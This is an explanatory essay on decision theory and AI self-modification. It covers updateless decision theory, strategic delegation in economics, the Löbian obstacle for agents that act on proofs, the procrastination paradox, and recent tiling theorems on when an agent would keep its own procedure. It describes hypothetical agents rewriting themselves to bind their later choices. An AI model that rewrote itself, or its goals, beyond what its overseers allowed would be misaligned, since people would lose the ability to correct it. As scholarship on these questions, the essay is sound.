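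Someone can reject the earlier viewpoint without accepting CDT. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggests that an agent could one-box in Newcomb's problem, by treating the prediction as dependent on their way of deciding, and still refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands heads. The agent doesn't know what is in box B when choosing, but already knows how the coin landed when deciding whether to pay.

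The disagreement is partly about what the later self wants. DiGiovanni assumes that it cares about what happens given what it now knows. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who maximizes total welfare across all of one's possible selves, so the self who sees heads gives up $10 for the self who would have seen tails. Dai likewise treats the probabilities of possible worlds as representing how much the agent cares about each one. An agent with such values could pay without deferring to its earlier self, and updating would change what it cares about, much as the discounter's daily recalculation does. But someone who cares only about the world they are actually in has no such reason to pay.

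### What an agent that can rewrite itself would do

AI researchers have a more practical reply to the time-slice view. An agent that can rewrite itself will do so while it still has the earlier viewpoint, and that viewpoint will then control the agent's later actions, whether or not the viewpoint has any authority. *UDT1.01* uses this as a reason to study updateless theories, because work on an AI's original decision procedure will be wasted if the AI will predictably overwrite it. LessWrong adds that self-modification is inherently risky, which gives designers a reason to start with a procedure the AI will want to keep.

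DiGiovanni accepts much of this. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and it might even be reasonable for it to convince itself that updatelessness is correct. Time-slice rationality permits this because the earlier self does what is best from its own perspective. But merely intending to pay is not binding, just as declaring support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. A resolution to go to the gym often works because skipping the gym would then feel bad. DiGiovanni doubts that a resolution to give up money would have the same effect on someone looking at the money, and worries that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve. If Omega foresees that someone's resolve will fail, that person gets nothing after tails. The reply is therefore stronger for programs that can edit their own code than for people.

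Even for programs, the reply does not support fully updateless choice. Suppose a CDT agent can first rewrite itself on Wednesday. If Omega will copy it on Thursday, a rule of paying after heads is worth $45, so the agent adopts it. But if Omega copied it on Monday and will not reveal the coin until Friday, the same rule would cost $5 on average and gain nothing by CDT's standard, so its successor will refuse. An EDT agent would write a successor that pays in both cases, but not if the agent had already seen the coin land heads by Wednesday. Both successors match the resolute agents in the earlier table, and neither is fully updateless.

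The reply also doesn't apply when there was no earlier self to do the rewriting. DiGiovanni's examples include arguments about what people should infer from their own existence. Some of these appeal to the policy a person would have chosen before knowing whether they would exist, but nobody was ever in that position. Similarly, an agent first switched on after the coin has landed heads, already knowing the result, never had a chance to rewrite itself beforehand. Anyone who argues that it should pay Omega has to show directly why the prior should govern its choice.

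## An owner who does better by appointing someone unlike himself

CDT and EDT agents would write successors that share their goals and differ only in how they make decisions. Economists have studied the reverse case, called *strategic delegation*. An owner hands a decision to a manager who makes decisions the same way but has different goals, because doing so serves the owner's own goals. John Vickers set out the idea in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and separately Steven Sklivas, developed it in 1987.

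### Two firms and one manager

Two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. They choose their outputs at the same time. If a firm makes q units and its rival makes r, the firm earns q × (90 − q − r), which is highest when q = (90 − r)/2. If both firms maximize profit, each makes 30 units and earns 30 × 30 = 900.

Now one owner publicly appoints a manager whose pay depends on the firm's profit plus 22.5 for every unit sold. We assume the owner adjusts the fixed part of the salary so that this manager costs no more than any other, which lets us leave pay out of the owner's profit. The manager chooses as if each unit cost 22.5 less to make, so the manager's best output is (112.5 − r)/2. The rival foresees this and cuts back to 22.5 units, while the manager makes 45. The owner earns 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.5, and the rival earns 506.25.

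The owner gains only because the rival cuts its output. When the rival makes 22.5 units, the owner would earn more if his own firm made only 33.75, but the rival would not have cut its output when facing an owner who was going to do that.

| Bonus per unit | Manager's output | Rival's output | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 1,012.5 |
| 45 | 60 | 15 | 900 |
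| 60 | 70 | 10 | 700 |

So the owner wants a manager who differs from him by a particular amount. A bonus of 45 eliminates the gain, and a larger bonus leaves him worse off than if he had run the firm himself.

If both owners delegate, the best bonus for each is 18. Each manager makes 36 units and each owner earns 648, less than the 900 each earned before delegating. But an owner who dismissed his manager while the other kept his would earn only 576. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers benefit because the price falls from 40 to 28.

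The kind of manager an owner should want depends on how the firms compete. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation pushes firms that compete on quantity toward perfect competition, and firms that compete on price toward collusion. Suppose two firms make similar products, and each sells 84 units, minus its own markup, plus half its rival's markup. Two profit maximizers set markups of 56 and earn 3,136 each. If one owner instead fines his manager 7.5 for every unit sold, the manager sets a markup of 60, and the rival responds with 57. The owner earns 3,150 and the rival 3,249. The owner does better with a manager who is less keen on sales than he is, and the rival also gains.

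It is less clear whether real owners write contracts for this reason. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested the predicted rewards and penalties for sales against data on managers' pay and could not confirm them.

### Keeping a procedure and keeping goals

The owner always prefers more profit to less, whereas Pyotr wants to bind his later self because his values may drift. The owner would still give up as much as 112.5 to appoint a manager. Both he and the manager maximize expected utility, but the best manager for him does not share his goals.

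This is an exception to the argument that goals are stable. Gandhi refuses the pill because he foresees what he would do after taking it. That reasoning works when a successor's goals affect the world only through the successor's own acts. The manager's goals also affect what the rival does, and the owner gains more from the rival's response than he loses from the distortion in his own firm's output.

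| Who chooses a successor | Successor keeps the goals? | Successor keeps the procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyotr, finding someone to run the estate | Yes | Yes |
| CDT agent, the Thursday before Newcomb's problem | Yes | No |
| Owner, appointing a manager with a sales bonus | No | Yes |
| Owner, appointing a profit-minded manager under orders to make 45 units | Yes | No |

The last row describes an older idea. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s with the point that a player can gain by using a commitment device, and gives the example of a delegate with irreversible instructions. A manager under a standing order to make 45 units earns the owner the same 1,012.5, because the rival cares only about how many units the manager will make.

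The two appointments give different results when circumstances change. Suppose demand falls after the appointment, so that the price is 70 minus total output, and both firms learn this before choosing their output. The manager with the bonus cuts output to 35 and earns the owner 437.5. The manager with the order still makes 45 and earns the owner 337.5, less than the 400 he would have made running the firm himself. An owner who can't foresee everything therefore has a reason to change the manager's goals but not the procedure.

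Whether the owner should also want a different procedure for himself depends on whether the rival can see how he thinks. If the rival can see only contracts, a private rule of making 45 units would earn the owner 675, because the rival would still make 30. If the rival could also see how he thinks, the same rule would earn him 1,012.5. He would then be reflectively inconsistent in Yudkowsky's sense, like a CDT agent that expects to face a Predictor.

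### Why the appointment has to be visible

If the bonus were secret, the rival would expect the owner's firm to make 30 units and would make 30 itself. The manager would make 41.25, and the owner would earn about 773 instead of 900.

The owner also can't rely on the rival to guess that there is a bonus. If the rival believed in it and made 22.5 units, the owner would do best by secretly leaving out the bonus and making 33.75 units, which would earn 1,139. A rival who understands this won't believe in the bonus, so both firms go back to making 30 units. A public contract has the same problem if the owner can quietly cancel it.

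Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts cannot work as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms that an owner includes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. For example, if everyone knows that salespeople in some trade won't work without a commission, a rival who hasn't read their contracts can still expect them to sell hard.

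Hidden contracts can also support threats, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. Suppose a firm's manager has a contract that rewards starting a price war against any newcomer. If potential newcomers believe this and stay away, the owner never has to pay for a price war, so he has no reason to secretly change the contract. A promise is harder to support this way, since the owner has to keep paying for it.

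In McClennen's game, Row decides whether to trust Column's promise. Column's private resolution to keep it doesn't reassure Row, but Column could publicly appoint a delegate who would lose more than 1 by taking advantage of Row.

Row need not be certain that the delegate will reciprocate. Let p be Row's probability that it will, and suppose that otherwise it will take advantage. Trusting gives Row 4 if the delegate reciprocates and 1 if it doesn't, while playing safe gives 3 or 2. Trusting is therefore worth 4p + (1 − p) and playing safe is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so Row trusts if p is above 1/2. Column could do better with a delegate who reciprocates *only if* Row trusts. Playing safe would then always give Row 2, so Row would trust if p were above 1/3. If Row played safe anyway, Column would still get 2.

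Column might also solve the problem by changing its decision procedure while keeping its goals. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that people should become *constrained maximizers*, who do their part in a fair cooperative scheme when they expect others to do theirs. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that such people benefit from their disposition because others will cooperate with them. But Row still has to be able to detect the change. Gauthier first supposes that people are transparent, so nobody can win Row's trust while planning to take advantage of it. He then drops this as unrealistic and assumes instead that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty.

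### Governments that cannot keep a promise

A government can be in Column's position even when it wants only what its citizens want. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose houses there would be worth 5 to the people who build them, protecting them would cost the government 8, and an unprotected flood would cause 20 in damage. Once the houses are there, the government should protect them. People know this, so they build, and society loses 3. If they had expected no protection, they would have built elsewhere.

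Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if each period's decision is the best one given everything that has already happened, and given that the government will make later decisions in the same way. This is how a sophisticated chooser plans. They show that a consistent policy is usually not the best one. In a two-period version, people's first-period choices depend on the policy they expect in the second. The best second-period policy satisfies

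direct effect on welfare + (effect on first-period choices × value of changing those choices) = 0

where each effect is that of a small change in the policy. By the second period, the earlier choices are over, so a government that does what is best at that point sets only the direct effect to zero. The two policies coincide only if the term in brackets is zero.

Their best-known application is to inflation. In a simple version, employment rises one point above its normal level for every point of inflation that people did not expect. Society would like employment to be 2 points above normal and inflation to be zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances from these two targets. If people expect zero inflation and get it, the loss is 2² + 0² = 4. But while they expect zero, the government can reduce the loss to 2 by choosing 1% inflation. People foresee this and expect more inflation,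 which gives the government a reason to choose even more. The process stops at 2% inflation, where employment is at its normal level and the loss is 8.

Economists call this *time inconsistency*, as they do the hyperbolic discounter's reversals, but here nobody's tastes change. Kydland and Prescott contrast their problem with one in which successive generations have different preferences, and they stress that the government is not short-sighted either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even if all households are identical and the government is perfectly benevolent. But she adds that objectives are less fully shared than they appear. The households have symmetric interests but are not a team, so each protects itself against inflation even though all would gain if all could be fooled.

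In 1982 the economists Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter noticed that a central bank's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the public as the Predictor. In the example above, keeping inflation at zero corresponds to one-boxing. Whatever people expect, the government does better by allowing some inflation. Its loss falls from 4 to 2 if they expect zero, and from 16 to 8 if they expect 2%. Yet it would rather people expected it to keep inflation at zero. As with the CDT agent on Thursday, whether the government is dynamically inconsistent depends on whether its original plan takes into account the effect on expectations.

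Unlike the Predictor's subject, a government usually faces the same choice again. Suppose that after one broken promise people would expect 2% inflation forever. By breaking its promise, the government would gain 2 this year and lose 4 in every later year. It will therefore keep its promise, even if it has no power to bind itself, as long as it gives each year more than a third of the weight it gives the year before. Stokey notes that a reputation for keeping promises depends on what people can observe. A central bank may do better to promise a fixed exchange rate, which everyone can check, than a rate of money growth, even if the exchange rate gives it looser control over inflation.

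### A central banker who dislikes inflation too much

Another solution is to give the decision to someone else. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

Adding shocks to the example shows why there is a limit. After people have formed their expectations, a shock, such as a bad harvest, changes employment by a random amount with mean zero and variance 13.5. The banker sees the shock and then chooses inflation, weighting squared inflation w times as heavily as society does.

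| Banker's weight on inflation, w | Average inflation | Variance of employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's own) | 2% | 3.4 | 14.75 |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0 | 12.50 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 8.6 | 13.43 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13.5 | 17.50 |

A stricter banker lowers expected inflation but does less to protect employment from shocks. With these numbers, society does best with a banker who puts exactly twice as much weight on inflation as society does. A banker who cares only about inflation would be worse than one who shares society's goals. Rogoff finds more generally that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

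The banker also has to be hard to overrule. In a year without a shock, people expect 1% inflation from the best banker, who delivers it, and society's loss is 5. But once people expect 1%, society would prefer 1.5%, which would reduce the loss to 4.5. If the government could step in whenever it liked, people would expect it to, and inflation would return to 2%.

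## Agents that act on proofs, and what it takes to trust a copy

Society gains from appointing a central banker unlike itself because the appointment changes what other people expect. When a successor affects the world only through its own acts, an agent that is satisfied with its way of deciding should be willing to hand over to an exact copy. But an agent that acts only on proof may be unable to approve a copy, even if it finds nothing wrong with its own way of deciding.

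### Why the copy fails the test

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents of this kind. Suppose a program controls a greenhouse that must never freeze. It reasons in a fixed system of axioms and rules, S, and performs an act only if it can prove in S that the act is safe, meaning that the greenhouse won't freeze as a result. One possible act is to hand control to a copy on a faster computer, which would use the same system and the same rule. To approve this, the program would need the following argument:

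1. The copy will perform an act only if S proves that the act is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. So every act the copy performs will be safe.

The program can establish step 1 by reading the copy's code, but it can't prove step 2 in S. It still relies on S whenever it acts.

The agent could do without step 2 if it could list everything the copy will do and prove each act safe. But a successor is useful partly because it works out things its predecessor has not. Demski and colleagues therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, that a theory of trust must cover agents that can't predict what their successors will do. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a research proposal, applies this principle to *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Trust is easy for such an agent,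 but no real computer seems able to work that way.

### Löb's theorem

The obstacle to step 2 is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that S can also prove.

Suppose P is the false statement that opening every vent in January is safe. If S could prove "if S proves P, then P is true", then by Löb's theorem it would prove P, and the program could open the vents and freeze the greenhouse. A system that could prove the same conditional for every statement would prove every statement, including the false ones.

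The theorem follows from a better-known result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This states that no consistent system of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, can prove its own consistency. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to S, and call the result S′.
3. S′ can now prove that S does not prove P.
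4. If S does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to S creates no contradiction. So S′ has proved its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, S′ must be inconsistent. But if adding "P is false" to S creates a contradiction, S proves P.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Even if S is perfectly reliable, and the copy therefore perfectly safe, the program can't prove that the copy is safe.

### Ever weaker successors

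The program can, however, approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be a system, and let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true. Let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. A program using S₅ can take step 2 for a successor that uses S₄, because S₅ includes the assumption that whatever S₄ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses S₃.

The line of programs eventually ends. A program that starts at level 1,000 and replaces itself once a day reaches level 0 in under three years. The last program can still run the greenhouse, but it can't hand over control to anything that acts on proofs in S₀. Starting at a higher level only delays this, and a program at any level still can't approve an exact copy of itself. This is also an odd form of self-improvement, because each generation can prove less than the one before.

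Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

### Whether this is a failure of endorsement

The greenhouse program has none of the conflicts that affected earlier agents. It has the same goal for the copy as for itself, and it can't identify any act of the copy's that it would prevent. Every act the copy performs will come with a proof that the program would accept if shown it. So the program need not be dynamically inconsistent, and it has no reason to think that another procedure would serve it better. The satisficer refused to build a copy worth 8 because it judged the copy not good enough, whereas the greenhouse program has made no such judgment, since it can't prove the copy either safe or dangerous.

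But for a program that may act only on proof, being unable to approve something has the same practical effect as disapproving of it. Suppose it must either hand over control to the copy or lock the vents shut forever, and it can prove only that locking them is safe. It will lock them, no matter how many tomatoes are lost. This looks just like a wish to bind a later self, although the program doesn't expect that self to do anything wrong.

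Whether the program's decision method "tiles" therefore depends on the definition. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require an agent to approve the construction of very similar agents, and the program fails this test. The definition in the first section requires only that the agent have no motive to remove the property. Whether the program passes depends on whether leaving a copy alone counts as an act that needs a proof.

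A small change in what a program has to prove can change whether it accepts a copy of itself, which also suggests that the trouble lies in the proof. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that answers two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants it and all its successors to accept the chocolate. The obvious rule is to accept a successor only after proving that it and every program that could later succeed it will accept chocolate. Under this rule, Löb's theorem prevents the program from accepting its own copy.

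The alternative is to redefine a "good" program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. To approve its copy, the program must now show that the copy accepts chocolate and that whenever the copy accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is good. The first is clear from the copy's code, and the second holds because the copy accepts a successor only after finding such a proof. The program can therefore approve its copy without showing that its proofs are true.

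But the program has now proved only that a proof will accompany each later successor. To conclude that the whole line will accept chocolate, one must also trust those proofs. The method is also brittle, because the program still rejects a candidate that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. Anyone who trusts the proof system would think this candidate just as safe.

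### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could take step 2 freely would have the opposite problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that simple approaches in a model based on formal logic tend to fail in one of two ways. Either the agent can't justify obviously safe changes to itself, or it reasons incorrectly and may put off an important task forever. The second failure is called the *procrastination paradox*.

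Suppose there is a new agent every day, forever, and each can press a button. All of them want someone to press it eventually, and it doesn't matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Today's agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that some later agent will.
2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
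3. So someone will press the button after today, and today's agent can leave it alone.

Every later agent can reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each agent has "proved" something false.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent also postponed its task forever, always planning to stop at the next step, because its preferences kept shifting. Here, every agent wants the same thing and approves of its successor. The plan to leave the button to someone else looks just as good on every later day, and no agent wants to bind another. The task still never gets done, even though the agents show every sign of consistency over time.

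A commenter quoted in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the argument is a recursion without a base case. The argument shows that each agent can pass the task to the next, but not that any agent ever presses the button. If the world lasts only ten days, the tenth agent can't pass the task on, so it presses the button, and the other nine were right to leave it alone. The same is true in an infinite world if the first agent builds in a countdown.

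This correctly identifies the faulty step, but a countdown eventually ends the line of trusted successors. The ever weaker proof systems are a countdown of this kind. If the first agent starts at level 1,000, the agent at level 0 can't trust any successor's proofs and has to press the button itself. This guarantees that the task gets done, but agents that need to trust their successors indefinitely must find another way to avoid the false proof.

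Impatience would remove the temptation to wait. If each day of delay reduced the value of pressing the button by a tenth, pressing it today would be worth 1 and leaving it to others would be worth at most 0.9. But the agents' reasoning would be no more reliable, and they might make the same mistake about a task that could wait without losing value.

### Trust without proof

Demski and colleagues avoid the Löbian obstacle by studying agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An expected utility maximizer also doesn't need proof that an action is safe before taking it. If the copy has a 99% chance of keeping the greenhouse warm and every alternative has a lower chance, the agent builds the copy.

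Small risks still add up over generations. If each handover has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that a hundred in a row go well is about 37%. A commenter on the chocolate post suggested that the risk could shrink each time. If it starts at 0.5% and halves with every handover, even an infinite series has at least a 99% chance of never going wrong. The post's author replied that this leaves open why an agent should trust its own probabilities about such questions.

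In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. Proving safety properties of the whole system now seems to Demski a better method than trying to prove that every act is safe.

The new approach defines trust between *agent-moments*. An agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision, and an agent over time is a collection of these. One agent-moment *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are possible. An agent might trust its later self when the only possible modification is a crude rewrite, but not when a subtler one is available. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments with those properties trust later ones, where the possible modifications include some that would remove the properties.

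The two agent-moments can belong to different agents. Demski and colleagues also ask when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions, and when an AI would be content to let people make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down. Their theorems, however, concern an agent's trust in itself.

### Why UDT 1.1 leaves itself alone

The theorems cover both versions of updateless decision theory: UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, and UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately.

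Some of the agent's possible actions are self-modifying, meaning they force it to give particular responses later. Each has a look-alike that forces nothing. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or go through the same motions without changing anything. Demski and colleagues use these look-alikes to define the *effective* version of a policy. They replace each self-modifying action with its look-alike and write the responses it would have forced directly into the policy. The resulting policy has the same outward behavior but never self-modifies.

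They then assume *Policy Fairness*, which requires that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Any such theorem needs an assumption like this, because otherwise the world might reward the mere act of rewriting, much as the Alphabetical Box rewards agents for how they choose.

The proof takes only a few lines. Consider any policy π that includes self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective version. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, it is its own effective version. By Policy Fairness,

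E(u given that the agent's policy is π) = E(u given that the agent's policy is eff(π))

UDT 1.1 chooses among all policies. So for every policy π that rewrites the agent, it can also choose eff(π), which is equally good and doesn't rewrite the agent. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent might rewire itself before the toss to pay after heads, a policy worth $45. The effective version of this policy is to pretend to rewire and then pay after heads anyway, which is also worth $45. A UDT 1.1 agent can follow the effective version, so it gains nothing by actually rewiring itself. An EDT agent would abandon the effective version after heads, so it needs the real rewiring.

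Policy Fairness excludes some realistic situations. Suppose the owner competing with another firm could either bind himself to make 45 units or only pretend to bind himself and then make 45 anyway. If the rival can tell the difference and ignores a sham commitment, binding himself earns the owner 1,012.5 and pretending earns him 675. An owner who used UDT 1.1 would then have good reason to bind himself. The theorem doesn't apply, because the rival responds to the commitment itself as well as to the number of units.

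Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying even where it applies. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another, and the result falls short of the Vingean Principle.

### What UDT 1.0 has to assume

UDT 1.0 chooses each response while uncertain about its other responses, so it is a better test of self-trust. But a theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude coordination failures like the one in the two-button case.

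The simplest way is to assume *Policy Coordination*, which requires that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's responses, taken separately, to be at least as good as its own response. The two-button case violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each press of green looks worse than pressing red.

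The proof from Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination is also short. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred some self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the agent would then have to judge the look-alike at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem in effect assumes it already believes its decisions are good.

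Their main theorem replaces these two assumptions with five others, and an example shows what each one does. Suppose a robot must accept or decline an offer on Friday. It can spend Monday either working or rewiring itself so that it is certain to accept.

| Monday | Accepts on Friday | Declines on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 10 | 6 |
| Pretends to rewire itself | 9 | 5 |

| Assumption | What it requires | In the example |
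|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, which is not its own and does not become self-modifying | Rewiring affects only Friday's response |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action is worth the same as its look-alike, supposing that the agent would give the forced response anyway | Rewiring is worth 9, the same as pretending and then accepting |
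| Faith in Joint Argmax | Supposing only that its later response will be the one in the best pair, the agent expects at least as much as from the best pair it could name | The robot expects at least 10 from working if Friday's response is "whichever is in the best pair" |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response it finds best by itself is also the one in the best pair | Accepting looks best by itself, and is in the best pair |
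| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which response this will produce | The robot is certain that on Friday it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends |

The proof starts from the value of rewiring and shows that some ordinary action is worth at least as much. Rewiring is worth 9 by the two fairness and modification assumptions. The best pair of ordinary actions, working and then accepting, is worth 10. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that working is still worth at least 10 if the robot supposes only that Friday's response will be the one in the best pair. Action Coordination implies that the robot will find that response best on Friday. The robot is certain that it will choose what it finds best, so working is worth at least 10 even without the supposition, and the robot has no reason to rewire itself.

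This argument fits the Vingean Principle better than the earlier ones do, since the robot reasons about how it will decide on Friday rather than which response it will give. But the argument favors working only if the robot is confident enough that it will accept. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that it will fail to follow its procedure on Friday and decline. Working is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and rewiring is worth 9, so the robot gives up a day's work to guarantee its later choice. It would do the same whenever it was less than 75% confident of accepting.

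Before 2025, it was only a conjecture that an agent using UDT would choose to keep using it, as the post quoted in *In defense of open minded UDT* notes. A commenter there thought the conjecture was probably false, at least for an evidential version of UDT, because an agent deciding at an earlier time is making a different decision from its later self. The 2025 theorems assume that this objection doesn't apply rather than refuting it. If the robot's choice to rewire itself gave evidence about other agents that its choice to accept did not, then rewiring and pretending could differ in value, and Fine-Grained Fairness would fail.

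### How much the agent must know about itself

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a very strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The assumption allows the agent to overestimate the value of its future choice but not to underestimate it. For example, if the robot could name a pair of actions worth 10 but expected only 8.5 from working and then doing "whatever turns out best", it would rewire itself to get 9.

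*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) tries to relax this requirement. It shows that if the agent undervalues its future choice by at most some amount, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by more than that amount. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average undervaluation shrinks to zero under certain conditions. In one version, the agent has to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though more and more rarely.

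This is weaker than the original theorem in a way that matters for self-modification. An average can shrink to zero even if the agent sometimes prefers a rewrite, and a single permanent rewrite may end learning. An agent that chooses only once can't use the method of trying everything.

Limited Self-Modification is also a severe restriction, since a program that can edit its code could change thousands of responses at once. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax it considerably, but not completely. An agent learns whether a change was good by seeing its results. If the change affects infinitely many later responses, the agent will never have seen all of them. *Tiling Without Omniscience* also leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own beliefs instead of using its predecessor's.

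The 2025 theorems assume that a rewrite is a special kind of action that always works. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and has the agent believe that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes this as an incremental improvement.

The largest gap concerns *computational uncertainty*, Demski and colleagues' term for an agent's uncertainty about the results of its own calculations. For example, an agent might know all the rules of arithmetic but not yet know the millionth digit of π. This is a particular problem for updateless theories, because an agent that follows one chooses according to its earliest beliefs. If the agent has hardly begun to think, those beliefs may be almost arbitrary, and letting them govern everything it does later would be foolish.

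A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests what a solution might look like. Omega now uses a biased coin, and before the toss every bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some demonstration flips. Suppose it shows ten, and all of them land heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 11/12. What the agent should do depends on how Omega predicts:

- In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads. Paying is worth (11/12) × −$10 + (1/12) × $100, a loss of about 83 cents, so a UDT 1.1 agent refuses. It would have paid after eight heads in eight flips, when the chance of heads is 9/10 and paying is worth $1.
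- In the other version, Omega considers everything the agent might have seen, and after tails it gives the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would pay. For each series of flips after which the agent would pay, the expected reward is $50 times the probability of that series, and the expected cost is at most $10 times it. So the agent pays whatever it has seen.

UDT 1.1 therefore acts on the demonstration flips exactly when Omega's prediction takes them into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. They build on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements the agent has not yet settled. But a line of thought has no obvious equivalent of an observation such as "the coin landed heads". The agent could use its complete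 state of belief instead, but a description of that state is too large for the agent to have assigned it a probability. Demski and colleagues sketch some ways around this, but so far they have only conjectures about what a theorem for such agents would need.

Even without this difficulty, someone has to supply UDT's prior, which *Coherent care* (Demski, 2026) counts as a real disadvantage. Any decision problem in which the agent's beliefs are accurate in the right way has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all such problems, because each needs a different prior. CDT and EDT need only the beliefs the agent has when it chooses. In the same essay, Demski was still trying to choose an achievable theorem to prove next.

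### Having no reason to change

All three theorems conclude that the agent does not *strictly prefer* to modify itself, which allows for ties. Suppose the robot lost nothing by spending Monday on rewiring, so that both rows of its table contained 10 and 6. Working and then accepting would be worth 10, the same as rewiring itself to accept, so the robot could do either. If it rewired itself, it would still accept on Friday, but that response would no longer come from UDT.

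UDT can therefore tile without being reflectively stable, since the agent may approve a successor that lacks its procedure, such as a fixed table of the same responses. The proof for UDT 1.1 depends on this kind of tie, because it matches every self-modifying policy with an equally good one that leaves the agent unchanged. As with the line of satisficers, a long series of indifferent choices could remove a property that no agent in the series wanted to lose. A designer who wants the procedure to last would need the agent to have a further reason to keep it, such as the procedure's ability to handle situations that a fixed table omits.

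Neither an agent's trust in its later self nor the stability of its goals shows that its values are good. Whether people should trust the agent depends on whether *they* would want to change it. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers might completely solve the problem of an AI's trust in its successors without learning much about when people can trust an AI.
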